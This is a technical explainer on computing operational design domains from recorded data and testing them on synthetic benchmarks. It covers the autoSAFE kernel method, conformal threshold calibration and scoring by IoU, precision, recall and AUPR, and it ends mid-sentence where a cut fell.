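# Testing data-derived operational design domains on synthetic benchmarks before real-world use

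## What is an operational design domain, and why derive one from data?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system's designers intend it to function safely. The idea comes from the car industry, where engineers needed to specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle can drive itself. Aviation, rail and shipping have since adopted it. Engineers use an ODD to decide which training data to collect and which situations to test. Once the system is in service, a monitor can compare current conditions with the ODD and trigger a fallback when they fall outside it. An ODD with incorrect boundaries therefore undermines training, testing and monitoring.

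Experts normally write the ODD by hand, early in development. Some newer methods instead compute its boundary from recorded operating conditions, producing a data-derived ODD. A sensible first test for such a method is a synthetic benchmark, in which developers draw points from an artificial region whose boundary is defined by a formula, give the method those points, and compare its reconstruction with the original region. It is unclear how far a good score carries over to a real car or aircraft.

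The most quoted definition of an ODD is in SAE J3016, the car industry's reference document on driving automation, which mentions "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" among the conditions an ODD may contain. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never explains what an "operating condition" is, and gives a simple example in which an automated car may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. On a country road, or at 90 km/h, that car is outside its ODD, even if it drives perfectly well.

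One example is VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines the system's ODD by its state variables. The other aircraft is at most 1,500 feet above or below, each aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the closest approach is 0 to 60 seconds away. The fifth variable is the system's previous advisory.

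The vocabulary is not quite settled. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions for a whole system and "ODD" for those of the AI component inside it. Shakeri uses "operational domain" more broadly, for the whole physical world that vehicles drive in, of which any one vehicle's ODD is a part. EASA's wording may change, since the agency has put a new issue of its AI concept paper out for comment.

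### Ranges and relations

Both examples above list parameters and the permitted values of each. An ODD also includes the relations between parameters, meaning the ways in which the value of one limits what another may be. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the list the taxonomy and the relations the ontology. It presents autoSAFE, a tool from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that computes an ODD from data. The paper first appeared in January 2026 and has since been heavily revised. The points taken from it here are in the revised version.

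Two of their examples illustrate the distinction. The tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and the right landing speed for an aircraft depends on weather and visibility. An approach speed and a wind speed can each be well within their own limits and still be a bad combination.

Some relations follow from physics. With a given grip on the road, doubling a car's speed quadruples the radius of its tightest turn, and nobody needs recorded data to find that out. Stefani and colleagues work through a similar case for VerticalCAS. They count two aircraft as nearly colliding when less than 100 feet of height separates them. If the other aircraft flies level, only the system's own aircraft can close the gap, at 3,200 feet per minute or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest height difference (in feet) from which a near-collision is still possible is

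h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 τ).

Ten seconds out, the limit is about 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,200 feet above no longer poses a threat, even though it is well within the listed altitude range. Beyond about 26 seconds, the limit reaches 1,500 feet and the whole range matters again.

Stefani and colleagues divided the parameter ranges into bins and got 192,000 combinations, after setting aside the previous advisory and holding the other aircraft's vertical rate fixed. The altitude limit, together with a rule that drops aircraft already moving apart, reduced this to 76,416 combinations that needed testing. If the engineers had worked from a plain list of ranges, they would have tested about two and a half times as many combinations as matter for safety.

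Other relations have no formula, so someone has to estimate them from observations. Weather is the usual example. Stefani and colleagues warn that such an estimate may reflect only a correlation, which then misleads anyone who treats it as a real constraint.

### How experts write an ODD

Werner and colleagues describe the manual process for aviation, which starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes who will use the system, for what, and in which scenarios. Developers use this document to draw up a hierarchy of attributes, grouped into scenery (whatever stays fixed in space), environment (mainly weather), and dynamic elements (other traffic and the system itself). They give each attribute a row in a table, with its range of values and a qualifier that marks it as included or excluded. They then refine the table against the scenarios and any existing standards, and experts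 review it for correctness and completeness. For the AI component, the developers add columns for the distribution of each parameter's values and the sensor that measures them.

The car industry's OpenODD format uses much the same headings, but it also makes the writer choose how to treat conditions that the description leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that the format's restrictive mode excludes these conditions and its permissive mode allows them. Werner and colleagues instead assume that any attribute missing from their table has no effect on the system, and they add that developers must check this assumption. An attribute may be missing only because nobody thought of it.

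These formats represent relations between attributes poorly. Under Werner and colleagues' table, the system must handle every combination of the attribute values marked "included", so the included region is a box. Shakeri's formal language has the same limit because each statement compares a single attribute with a fixed value, and Christensen and colleagues point out that it cannot handle constraints on combinations. Shapes with flat sides (convex polytopes) do better because they can cut a corner off the box, but they cannot follow a curved relation.

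Richer notations have a different problem. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, observes that a conventional ontology cannot express that summer is warmer than winter, because it holds only logical rules. A Bayesian network can express this by attaching to each condition a table of its probabilities given the conditions it depends on. These tables grow quickly with the number of dependencies. A condition that depends on five others with four possible values each needs 1,024 rows, and whenever an engineer splits or merges a range, the tables downstream have to change too. Wiesbrock instead has experts state how often each condition occurs on its own and describe the dependencies as functions, and an algorithm fills in the rest. He demonstrates this method on automatic train operation. It makes the model much easier to maintain, but still requires an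 expert who knows what the functions look like.

Christensen and colleagues note that a description from first principles may be missing or incomplete for legacy systems and complex environments. An old system may have years of operating logs but no usable record of the limits its designers had in mind. In a complex environment, the relations between operating conditions may depend on processes, such as weather, that nobody can write out beforehand. The logs may then be the only record of how operating conditions relate to one another. If aircraft have always landed more slowly in one kind of weather than in another, the recorded points show that pattern whether or not anyone understands it. A method such as autoSAFE builds its region around those points and scores any new condition by how strongly nearby recorded ones support it. Christensen and colleagues present the method as support for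 existing practice, most useful where expert knowledge is limited.

### Three regions that can differ

Deriving an ODD from logs brings in a complication that the written table mostly hides. At least three regions are in play:

- the recorded region, where data were collected;
- the intended region, where the designers mean the system to operate;
- the safe region, where it actually works safely.

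It is tempting to treat them as one. An earlier aviation paper shows how they come apart. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, imagine a machine-learned component that assists during take-off. Its specification has two parameters: speed, from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, and altitude, from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. That is the intended region, minus a corner or so. (An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet satisfies both ranges, but no runway exists at that height.)

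Suppose the developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on. The recorded region then stops at zero feet, while the intended region extends 1,300 feet lower. The intended speed limit of Mach 0.4 may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or the limit should have been something like Mach 0.5.

The safe region differs because the specification can omit an attribute that affects the component, which is harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues consider a take-off at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, well within both the specification and the range of the training data. The specification has no entry for air temperature, which was assumed to have no effect. But in warmer air than the developers collected their data in, the component wrongly responds as though the aircraft were at Mach 0.225. A monitor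 that reads only speed and altitude cannot catch the error, because both are within their expected ranges.

Kaakai and colleagues make distinctions of this kind by sorting the data a component may meet into points that are ordinary relative to an ODD, points on its edges or corners, points outside it, and points that only seem to belong inside, such as the warm-air take-off. For each category, they work out what may go wrong and which safeguards apply. The scheme was meant to contribute to a joint American and European standard for AI in aviation, and the European draft, ED-324, went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The paper does not provide a procedure for deriving an ODD's boundary from a set of records, and its categories can be applied only after somebody has drawn that boundary.

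The recorded region can be much smaller than the intended one. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS states from earlier simulations, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. The low coverage is unsurprising because those simulations were not meant to cover the ODD, but the same will be true of most logs that a developer inherits. A boundary drawn closely around such data would leave out most of the conditions the system is intended for. Recorded conditions are also not necessarily safe, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the region their method computes.

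### Why the first tests use artificial regions

A computed boundary can accept a condition that belongs outside the domain (a false inclusion) or reject one that belongs inside it (a false exclusion). Counting these errors requires a set of test conditions and the correct answer for each. In real use, developers don't have the correct answers, because if they already knew the true boundary, they would have little reason to compute one.

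The developer can hold back some of the records, build the region from the rest, and count how many of the held-back records it rejects. This gives a fair estimate of false exclusions, at least for conditions like those in the log. This test can't detect false inclusions, because a method that accepted every condition would get a perfect score. To detect them, the developer needs conditions known to lie outside the domain, and logs of normal operation contain few of these because operators avoid them.

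An artificial region removes the difficulty because the developer knows its exact boundary. For example, the region could be the ring of points (x, y) for which x² + y² lies between 1 and 4. The developer draws a thousand points from the ring and gives them to the method without the formula, then scatters new test points over the whole plane and checks the method's classification of each against the formula. If the method has wrongly filled in the hole in the middle, the developer can count the test points it falsely included there. The trial is easy to repeat with fewer points or a region of another shape.

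Some real systems, such as VerticalCAS, have published parameter ranges, so Christensen and colleagues could compare a region computed from logged states with a known operational design domain (ODD). They note that where no independent ODD exists, a developer needs held-out data labelled as inside or outside the domain.

The ring example gives a clean answer, but its recorded and intended regions coincide by construction, because the points come from the same region that the method should find. The example also has no safe region, because it includes no system that may or may not work there.

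Field validation checks the ODD and its monitor against the conditions and outcomes that a system meets in real operation. It can reveal a missing parameter, such as air temperature. New UN rules for automated driving call for track testing and real-world trials in addition to simulation (UN News, 2026).

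## How does a method turn recorded conditions into a region?

AutoSAFE, the DLR tool, builds its region from anchor points, which are recorded conditions accepted as inside the ODD. It scores a condition against each anchor point, and the score falls from 1 at the anchor towards 0 with distance. The tool then combines the condition's scores into a single number between 0 and 1, called its affinity. The condition counts as inside the ODD when its affinity reaches a cutoff, called the membership threshold.

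In the January 2026 version of their paper, Christensen and colleagues left the user to choose the threshold and the constants that control how far an anchor's influence reaches. In the revised version, the algorithm computes both from the data.

### From records to anchor points

The revised algorithm first sets aside a random part of the records for calibration. It uses these records only to set the threshold at the end, never as anchor points.

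The algorithm then merges duplicates among the remaining records. For example, a logger that stores altitude in steps of 25 feet will repeatedly write the same values while an aircraft cruises. The developer enters the resolution of each recorded parameter, and the algorithm divides the parameter space into cells of that size. In each occupied cell, it keeps only the record closest to the cell's average. It stores the number of merged records but doesn't use it to shape the region.

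Without merging, copies would distort the region in two ways. Each copy adds its own support, so an anchor that gives a condition a score of 0.1 would give it 0.65 if the anchor appeared ten times. Copies also reduce the typical distance between neighbours, which the algorithm uses to set every anchor's reach. If more than half the records had an exact copy, that distance would be zero. On synthetic data, Christensen and colleagues compared the region computed from a log with duplicates to the region from the same log without them. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.685 without merging and 0.936 with it. Merging correctly depends on the developer entering the right resolution, because cells that are too wide combine conditions that differ.

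The method does not merge the calibration records, because the threshold has to suit the conditions the system will meet and how often it will meet them. If a system spends half its time in cruise, about half of its calibration records should come from cruise.

### How far each anchor reaches

AutoSAFE places a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function, on each anchor. The local affinity that anchor i gives to a condition x is

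α_i(x) = exp(−½ Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / v_ik),

where k runs over the parameters and v_ik is the kernel's variance (its width squared) along parameter k. In its general form, a Gaussian kernel for n parameters has a matrix of n² entries, which lets it tilt in any direction. The DLR authors keep only the n variances, so their kernels can stretch along the parameter axes but can't tilt.

The variance depends on d_ik, the distance along parameter k between the anchor and its nearest neighbour:

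v_ik = (κ − λ) exp(−η d_ik) + λ.

Here κ is the largest possible variance, and η controls how fast the variance shrinks as the neighbour gets further away. The floor λ keeps the variance large enough for the calculation to be numerically stable. The variance shrinks with distance because conditions in a dense cluster of records probably belong to the ODD, while a lone record may be an outlier and should support less of the space around it.

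All three constants come from the median gap d̃, which is the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour:

η = γ / d̃, κ = (s d̃)², λ = e⁻¹⁰ κ.

By default γ = 1 and s = √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. An anchor whose neighbour is very close therefore gets a width of s median gaps, which is about 2.6 gaps with 1,000 anchors and 3.7 gaps with the 622,110 anchors of the VerticalCAS data. If the neighbour is one median gap away along a parameter, the variance along that parameter drops to 37% of the maximum, and at three gaps it drops to 5%. The slow growth of s is meant to support a proof that the region converges to the true one as anchors accumulate.

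Tying the constants to the median gap also makes the result independent of the unit of length. Switching positions from kilometres to metres makes every gap 1,000 times larger. If κ and η stay at 1, kernels that used to bridge the gaps now fall far short of the next anchor. The calibrated kernels grow with the gaps, so the affinities stay the same.

The method works directly only if all parameters change by the same factor. When a data set mixes feet, feet per minute and seconds, the developer must first rescale each parameter to a common range, such as −1 to 1. The bounds chosen for this rescaling affect which anchors count as nearest neighbours.

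### Combining the kernels

The algorithm combines the local affinities as

α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(x)).

This is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. The result stays between 0 and 1, and several moderate scores can combine into a high one.

For example, three anchors at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) have nearest neighbours 1, 1 and 2 away, so the median gap is 1. With N = 3, κ is ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and η is 1, and the floor is negligible. The first anchor's nearest neighbour is 1 away along the x-axis and 0 along the y-axis, so the first anchor's variance is 1.099 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.404 along x and 1.099 × e⁰ = 1.099 along y.

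| Anchor | Variance along x | Variance along y | Local affinity at (0.5, 0.5) | Local affinity at (3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.404 | 1.099 | 0.655 | 0.00001 |
| (1, 0) | 0.404 | 1.099 | 0.655 | 0.0063 |
| (0, 2) | 1.099 | 0.149 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| All three combined | | | 0.881 | 0.0064 |

A threshold of 0.5 would accept the point (0.5, 0.5), which lies among the anchors, and reject (3, 0.5), which lies well away from them.

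A kernel narrows along the line to its nearest neighbour and keeps its full width at right angles to that line. In the example, the affinity is 0.70 one unit below the first anchor, at (0, −1), but only 0.30 one unit to the left, at (−1, 0), even though there are no records in either direction. The third anchor is the most isolated of the three, yet it has the full width along x because its neighbour happens to have the same x value. This probably evens out with thousands of anchors, whose neighbours lie in all directions, but with few anchors it will affect the shape of the region.

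### Making room for exclusion samples

Some logs also contain exclusion samples, which are recorded conditions labelled as outside the ODD. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so the algorithm can't give these conditions an affinity of zero. The developer instead sets a ceiling, ξ, on the affinity at an exclusion sample.

After setting the kernel widths, the algorithm computes the affinity at every exclusion sample. If any affinity is above the ceiling, the algorithm takes the sample with the highest affinity, finds the kernel that contributes most there, and multiplies that kernel's variances by a fixed factor c between 0 and 1. It repeats this until no exclusion sample has an affinity above the ceiling.

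Suppose that (0.5, 0.5) in the example is an exclusion sample, with ξ = 0.1 and c = 0.5. Six halvings, three for each of the first two anchors, lower its affinity from 0.881 to 0.067. But each halving shrinks a kernel on all sides, so the affinity at (0, −0.5), on the far side of the first anchor, also falls, from 0.92 to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, that condition drops out of the region too, although it is much closer to an accepted record than to the excluded one.

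Christensen and colleagues prove that the loop ends if no exclusion sample coincides with an anchor. As a kernel narrows, its score at every point other than its own anchor approaches zero, so after a finite number of cuts its contribution at every exclusion sample is negligible. If the log records the same condition as both inside and outside, no kernel width can exclude it, because the affinity at an anchor is always 1. A missing parameter could produce this conflict. For example, if temperature were not recorded, the take-off component that failed only in warm air would have good and bad records at the same speed and altitude.

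The ceiling applies only at the recorded exclusion samples, so it doesn't protect an unsafe area that has none. The authors therefore recommend using it in addition to exclusions written by experts. The developer also has to justify the value of ξ. Aviation's assurance levels, which rank systems by how severe a failure would be, don't translate into a number for affinity.

### Setting the threshold

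The last step, called split-conformal calibration, uses the calibration records to set the affinity threshold. The developer chooses a false-exclusion budget ε, the share of valid conditions that the ODD may wrongly reject. The algorithm then computes the affinity of each of the N_cal calibration records and takes the k-th lowest value as the threshold, where k is ε(N_cal + 1) rounded down.

With 99 calibration records and a budget of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity. If a future record comes from the same source as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten. The chance of a false exclusion is therefore at most 10%. The method needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration records, or 9 for a budget of 10% and 99 for 1%.

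The algorithm then checks that the threshold is higher than ξ. If the threshold in the example were 0.05, the exclusion sample, with its affinity of 0.067, would be back inside the region. Affinities also cluster near 1 when there are many anchors. In the VerticalCAS data, ordinary computer arithmetic rounded the affinity to exactly 1 for 26.3% of the evaluation points. The tool avoids this by ranking and comparing values of ln(1 − α) instead.

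The cap on false exclusions holds whatever the shape of the data and however poor the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that this type of guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. A tool that assigned affinities at random would still reject only about 10% of valid records, but it would also accept about 90% of everything else. A developer therefore cannot tell whether the region has the right shape from the fact that it meets the budget.

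*One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) notes that valid records alone can't reveal false inclusion. The DLR paper acknowledges this limit. It reports tests of the calibration on three synthetic regions, where false-exclusion rates were between 9.85% and 10.35% for a budget of 10%. Across all the budgets tried, the tool also rejected 93.6% to 99.8% of the points outside the known regions. The false-exclusion rates follow from the calibration, but the rejection rates depend on how well the kernels fit these regions and could be much lower for another region.

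The cap is also an average over possible calibration sets, so any one set may give a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lenient. For a 10% budget, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula gives the true false-exclusion rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration records and about 1 point with 1,000. They suggest that 1,000 records are enough for most purposes.

The budget for rejected records applies to all conditions together. If a tenth of the records come from winter, a region that rejects every winter condition and nothing else stays within a 10% budget. Calibrating a separate threshold for each important group fixes this, provided that each group has enough records.

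### When future records differ from past ones

The ranking argument holds only if the future record is exchangeable with the calibration records. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition, but records can also meet it without being independent.

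*Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026), which applies conformal calibration to loss of traction in vehicles, identifies the strong correlation between successive telemetry readings as a threat to exchangeability. In autoSAFE, the random split would make this correlation a problem. A calibration record from the middle of a flight will usually have anchors recorded moments before and after it in the same flight, so its affinity will be high. Records from a new flight have no such anchors, so the threshold would be too strict for them, and the system could reject far more than the budgeted share of valid conditions.

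Evidence from forecasting is somewhat reassuring. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes that split-conformal calibration often performs well on time series, even though they clearly violate its main assumption, and tries to explain why. It is unclear how far this applies to AutoSAFE, which scores the conditions themselves. In forecasting, the scores are usually prediction errors, and a good model's errors tend to be less correlated than the series itself.

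A safer approach would be to hold out whole flights or drives. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) does this for control systems. It assumes exchangeability between complete trajectories and allows any correlation within one. An ODD developer could similarly give each held-out flight a single score, such as its lowest affinity, and rank the flights. The guarantee would then cover whole flights, but it would need much more data, because a 1% budget would take at least 99 held-out flights instead of 99 records.

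Even this guarantee fails if operations change. *Robust Validation* (2020) stresses that a shift in the distribution of the inputs alone is enough to break it, as would happen if an operator opened a new route. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two corrections. If the developer knows how much more or less often each condition will occur, they can reweight the calibration records to match. If conditions drift slowly, they can give recent records more weight. Neither correction can make up for conditions missing from the calibration records. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method under a shift of this kind.

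Bad records in the calibration set push the threshold the other way. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that outliers in the calibration data often make the test reject too few records, so it catches fewer real outliers. In one of its examples, 5% of the calibration data is contaminated and the error budget is 2%, so the lowest-scoring 2% of records may all be outliers, which then determine the threshold. For an ODD, this would make the region too large. A developer who sees few false exclusions might take that as a good sign.

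### Other ways to enclose data

Conformal calibration also works with methods other than autoSAFE. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes it as a wrapper for any one-class classifier, meaning any method that learns only from accepted examples. A developer could therefore apply the same budget to most of the alternatives below, which differ mainly in how they score a condition.

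The convex hull is the simplest method. It is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It needs no settings. However, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that it cannot represent holes, gaps between clusters or boundaries that curve inwards. They suggest testing the data for holes and separate clusters first, and using the hull only if there are none.

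Kernel density estimation also puts a bell-shaped kernel on every record, but it averages the kernels to estimate how often each condition occurs, and accepts conditions above a density cutoff. Adding a million cruise records to a log therefore lowers the estimated density of landing conditions, which may fall below the cutoff. AutoSAFE doesn't divide by the number of records, so it avoids this effect, though the new records would still change its median gap.

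A Gaussian mixture describes the data with a few broad bell-shaped distributions instead of one per record. DLR's version fits mixtures of one, two, four and eight distributions and selects among them using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The resulting description is compact and works well if the data form a few rounded clusters.

Nearest-neighbour distance scores a condition by how far it is from the closest records (DLR used the five nearest). *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) describes a closely related method that Devroye and Wise proposed in 1980. It draws a ball of the same radius around every record and accepts any condition that falls inside at least one ball. The radius shrinks as records accumulate. AutoSAFE resembles a version of this method with soft edges and a separate size for each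 ball.

A one-class support vector machine uses a kernel to map the records into a space with many more dimensions, then looks for the flat surface that separates them from the origin by the widest margin. A setting called ν caps the share of training records that can fall on the origin's side. Only the records on or beyond the surface, called support vectors, are needed to classify new conditions. In *Data-driven approximation of differential inclusions and application to detection of transportation modes*, Aubin-Frankowski and Petit (2020) needed only 10 to 30 support vectors for data sets of about 500 and 15,000 points. They used a variant that fits the smallest possible sphere around the mapped records, which gives the same region when the kernel is Gaussian.

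Schweidtmann and colleagues describe the kernel width as challenging to choose automatically. Aubin-Frankowski and Petit found that widening the kernel does not always enlarge the region, so a developer can't assume that a narrower kernel is the more cautious choice. In autoSAFE, however, scaling up all the kernel variances at a fixed threshold can only add conditions to the region.

An isolation forest instead cuts the parameter space repeatedly at random until each record is alone in its own compartment. Conditions that take few cuts to isolate are probably unusual. Each series of cuts forms a tree, and DLR's version averages across 200 such trees.

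El-Yaniv and Nisenson observe that nearly all earlier work in this field amounts to rejecting regions where data are sparse. That suits intrusion detection, where unusual behaviour is itself suspicious, but it suits an ODD less well because designers may intend a system to handle rare conditions.

The settings of the competing methods affect any comparison with autoSAFE. For kernel density estimation, the DLR study used whichever of six kernel widths gave the training records the highest likelihood. This rule favours narrow kernels, because each record sits under the peak of its own kernel, and the peak gets higher as the kernel gets narrower. The published scores may therefore understate how well kernel density estimation can perform. Choosing the width on held-out records would avoid this problem.

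### Why DLR built another method, and what it costs

The DLR researchers wanted a method whose output certification authorities could reproduce and inspect. The same records should give the same region in any order, and the result should not depend on a random starting point for training. They rejected neural networks in the January version for this reason. When they shuffled the records 20 times, the kernel widths were identical and the affinities differed by at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. An engineer can also trace any accepted condition back to the anchors that support it.

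This is a good argument against neural networks, and to a lesser extent against isolation forests and mixtures fitted from random starting points. It gives little reason to prefer autoSAFE to the convex hull, kernel density estimation or nearest-neighbour distance, whose formulas don't depend on the order of the records either. Christensen and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling only for their own tool. AutoSAFE also picks its calibration records at random, and the developer has to document the random seed.

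Its main computational burden in use is that every query involves every anchor. With 600,000 anchors and five parameters, 10,000 queries took 3.17 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Using only the 512 nearest anchors cut this to 1.52 seconds but changed 3.22% of the decisions. All of these decisions changed from inside to outside the region, because leaving out kernels can only lower the affinity. Building the region takes longer, since the basic algorithm compares every pair of anchors and re-evaluates all the kernels after each adjustment for exclusion samples. Each aviation experiment ran for about 11 to 14 hours.

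AutoSAFE is less accurate when parameters are closely related because its kernels cannot tilt. It represents such a relation only through the positions of the anchors, and each kernel extends past the edge of a narrow diagonal band. In a synthetic test with 100 anchors in such a band, the overlap with the true region was 0.187, and kernels that could tilt raised it to 0.261. Using 1,000 anchors helped much more, raising the overlap to 0.808 even without tilting.

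The paper describes the procedure as fully automated, but the developer must first supply inputs that include the recording resolutions, the false-exclusion budget, the ceiling for exclusion samples and the bounds for rescaling the parameters. Two teams that choose different rescaling bounds can get different regions from the same log.

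## How is a synthetic benchmark built, and how is recovery scored?

The true region is known in a synthetic benchmark, so we can use one to settle questions such as which of those two teams drew the better boundary. We can't settle that with a real log.

The simplest region that Christensen and colleagues use is a square in which two parameters, x₁ and x₂, each run from −5 to 5, minus the corner where x₂ is less than x₁ − 3. They draw the anchor points uniformly inside this region, though real logs are never this even. The test points come from a larger box, here the square from −10 to 10, and the formula labels each one as inside or outside the region. Some test points must lie outside the region to detect a method that extends it too far.

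Each run uses 100,000 test points. On the cut square, the DLR researchers varied the number of anchors from 3 to 10,000 and repeated every setting with five random seeds. Their comparison with other methods uses 1,000 anchors and only one seed, so differences of a few thousandths between methods may be due to chance.

### The regions and the faults they can expose

A method may do well on one shape and badly on another, so the benchmark includes several shapes. The table's last column gives the share of a doubled test box that each region fills.

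| Region | Definition | Fault it can expose | Share of test box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut square | −5 to 5 in both parameters, x₂ ≥ x₁ − 3 | Treating the parameters as independent ranges | 18.9% |
| Ring | 1 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 16 | Filling a hole | 11.8% |
| Two discs | Radius 1.5 around (−2.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 2.5) | Bridging the gap between clusters | 3.5% |
| Curved band | x₂ within 1 of 0.4x₁² − 2 | Filling the inside of a bend | 4.2% |
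| Rotated band | x₂ within 0.6 of ρx₁, for ρ = 0, 1 and 3 | Blurring a tight link between parameters | 3.0%, 2.9%, 1.0% |
| Five-parameter region | −5 to 5 in all five, x₂ ≥ x₁ − 3, sum of squares ≤ 60 | Losing the boundary when anchors are sparse | At most 2.4% |

For simple methods, a developer can work out the right score in advance. The convex hull of the two discs is a rectangle 3 wide and 7.07 long, with half a disc at each end. Its area is 21.2 + 7.1 = 28.3, and the discs cover 14.1 of that. A method that returned the exact hull would therefore have an intersection over union (IoU, the shared area divided by the combined area) of 0.50. The measured value was 0.488, slightly lower because 1,000 anchors don't quite reach the edges of the discs, so their hull misses a thin strip all the way round. The same calculation for the curved band gives 0.350, compared with a measured 0.338.

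The ring is a weaker test than it looks. Its hole has a radius of 1 and its outer edge a radius of 4, so the hole takes up only a sixteenth of the full disc. The ring is meant to expose methods that fill the hole, but a method that filled it completely could still have an IoU of 0.94.

The rotated band is meant to show what happens as the link between two parameters gets steeper, but the band also gets thinner. Its perpendicular width is 1.2 at ρ = 0, 0.85 at ρ = 1 and 0.38 at ρ = 3, so a lower score at a steeper slope may reflect the thinness as well as the tilt. Comparing upright and tilted kernels at the same slope avoids this problem.

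The five-parameter region has no hole, gap or inward bend. It can test whether a method handles sparse anchors, but not whether a method that excludes the ring's hole in two dimensions would also exclude a hole in five.

### Precision, recall and IoU

Precision is the share of accepted test points that are truly inside the region, and recall is the share of truly inside points that the method accepts. IoU combines the two:

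1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1.

A method with precision and recall of 0.9 has an IoU of 0.82, so IoU tends to look harsher than either.

A method can score above zero without learning the region's shape. The missing corner of the cut square is a triangle with two sides of length 7, so its area is 24.5, which leaves 75.5 of the square's 100 for the region. The test box has an area of 400. A method that accepted every condition would have a recall of 1, and its precision and IoU would both be 75.5 / 400 = 0.189. A method that learned only the two ranges would accept the full square and score 0.755 on both, the same as an expert's plain table of ranges, while missing the relation between the parameters entirely.

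IoU penalizes false inclusion and false exclusion about equally per unit area. For an ODD, these errors are rarely equally serious, because false inclusion lets the system run where its designers did not intend it to, while false exclusion only makes it stop too often. Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. All of these scores also depend on the membership threshold. The DLR comparison of IoU on the ring, the discs and the curved band used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of a calibrated one, so its scores don't test the calibration step.

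The January 2026 version of the paper relied on R² values that are easy to misread. It computed precision and recall at many thresholds, once against the known region and once against the convex hull of the anchors, and reported how closely the two sets of curves agreed. R² was 0.9855 for precision and 0.9987 for recall. These values compare the hull with the known region and don't measure how well the method recovered either. A poor method could also get a high R² if the hull and the region had nearly the same shape, as they do for a cut square with plenty of anchors. The revised version uses R² only to judge when the hull can stand in for a known region.

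### How far out the errors lie

Suppose one method fills the hole in the ring, and another leaves the hole open but accepts a strip 0.12 wide around the outer edge. Both wrongly accept an area of π, so their precision, recall and IoU are identical, even though the first method has accepted a whole set of conditions that never occurred in the data and the second has slightly blurred the edge.

To tell such cases apart, Christensen and colleagues measure how far the false inclusions lie from the boundary. They average the distance from each wrongly accepted test point to the nearest test point that is truly inside. This slightly overstates the true distance, because the nearest inside point is rarely on the boundary. In a hole of radius 1, the average distance to the edge is exactly one third. For the convex hull, which fills the hole, they measured 0.358.

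An error of 0.025 hardly matters in two dimensions, but the error grows quickly with more parameters. In a doubled five-parameter box, each of the same 100,000 points would be about 1.3 units from its nearest neighbour, making the measure too coarse to detect a thin strip. With real parameters, the distance also depends on how the developer rescales units such as feet and seconds.

The paper also reports the largest distance from the known region at which its method still accepts a point. This is the width of the halo, the strip outside the region that the method wrongly accepts. The largest distance is more informative than an average if a single wrongly accepted point could cause an accident, but random test points may miss the farthest one.

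### Scoring without a threshold

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) does not require choosing a single threshold. The developer sorts the test points by affinity, lowers the threshold from the highest affinity, and plots precision against recall at each step. If every inside point ranks above every outside point, the area under this curve is 1.

AUPR measures only the order of the points. A method that gives every inside point an affinity of 0.95 and every outside point 0.90 has a perfect AUPR, but with a threshold of 0.5 it accepts every point. Something similar happened in DLR's five-parameter test, where the ranking was fairly good but the region at 0.5 was far too large. A good AUPR shows that a suitable threshold might exist, but the developer still has to find it.

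AUPR also slightly disadvantages the convex hull, which only classifies points as inside or outside. If the hull misses a thin rim of the region, that rim scores no higher than a point at the far corner of the test box. A method with graded scores can miss the same rim and still rank it above distant points, which raises its AUPR.

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, point out that random guessing has an AUPR equal to π, the share of test points that are inside. It would score 0.189 on the cut square but only 0.035 on the two discs. Even the worst possible ranking, with every outside point placed above every inside one, gets more than zero:

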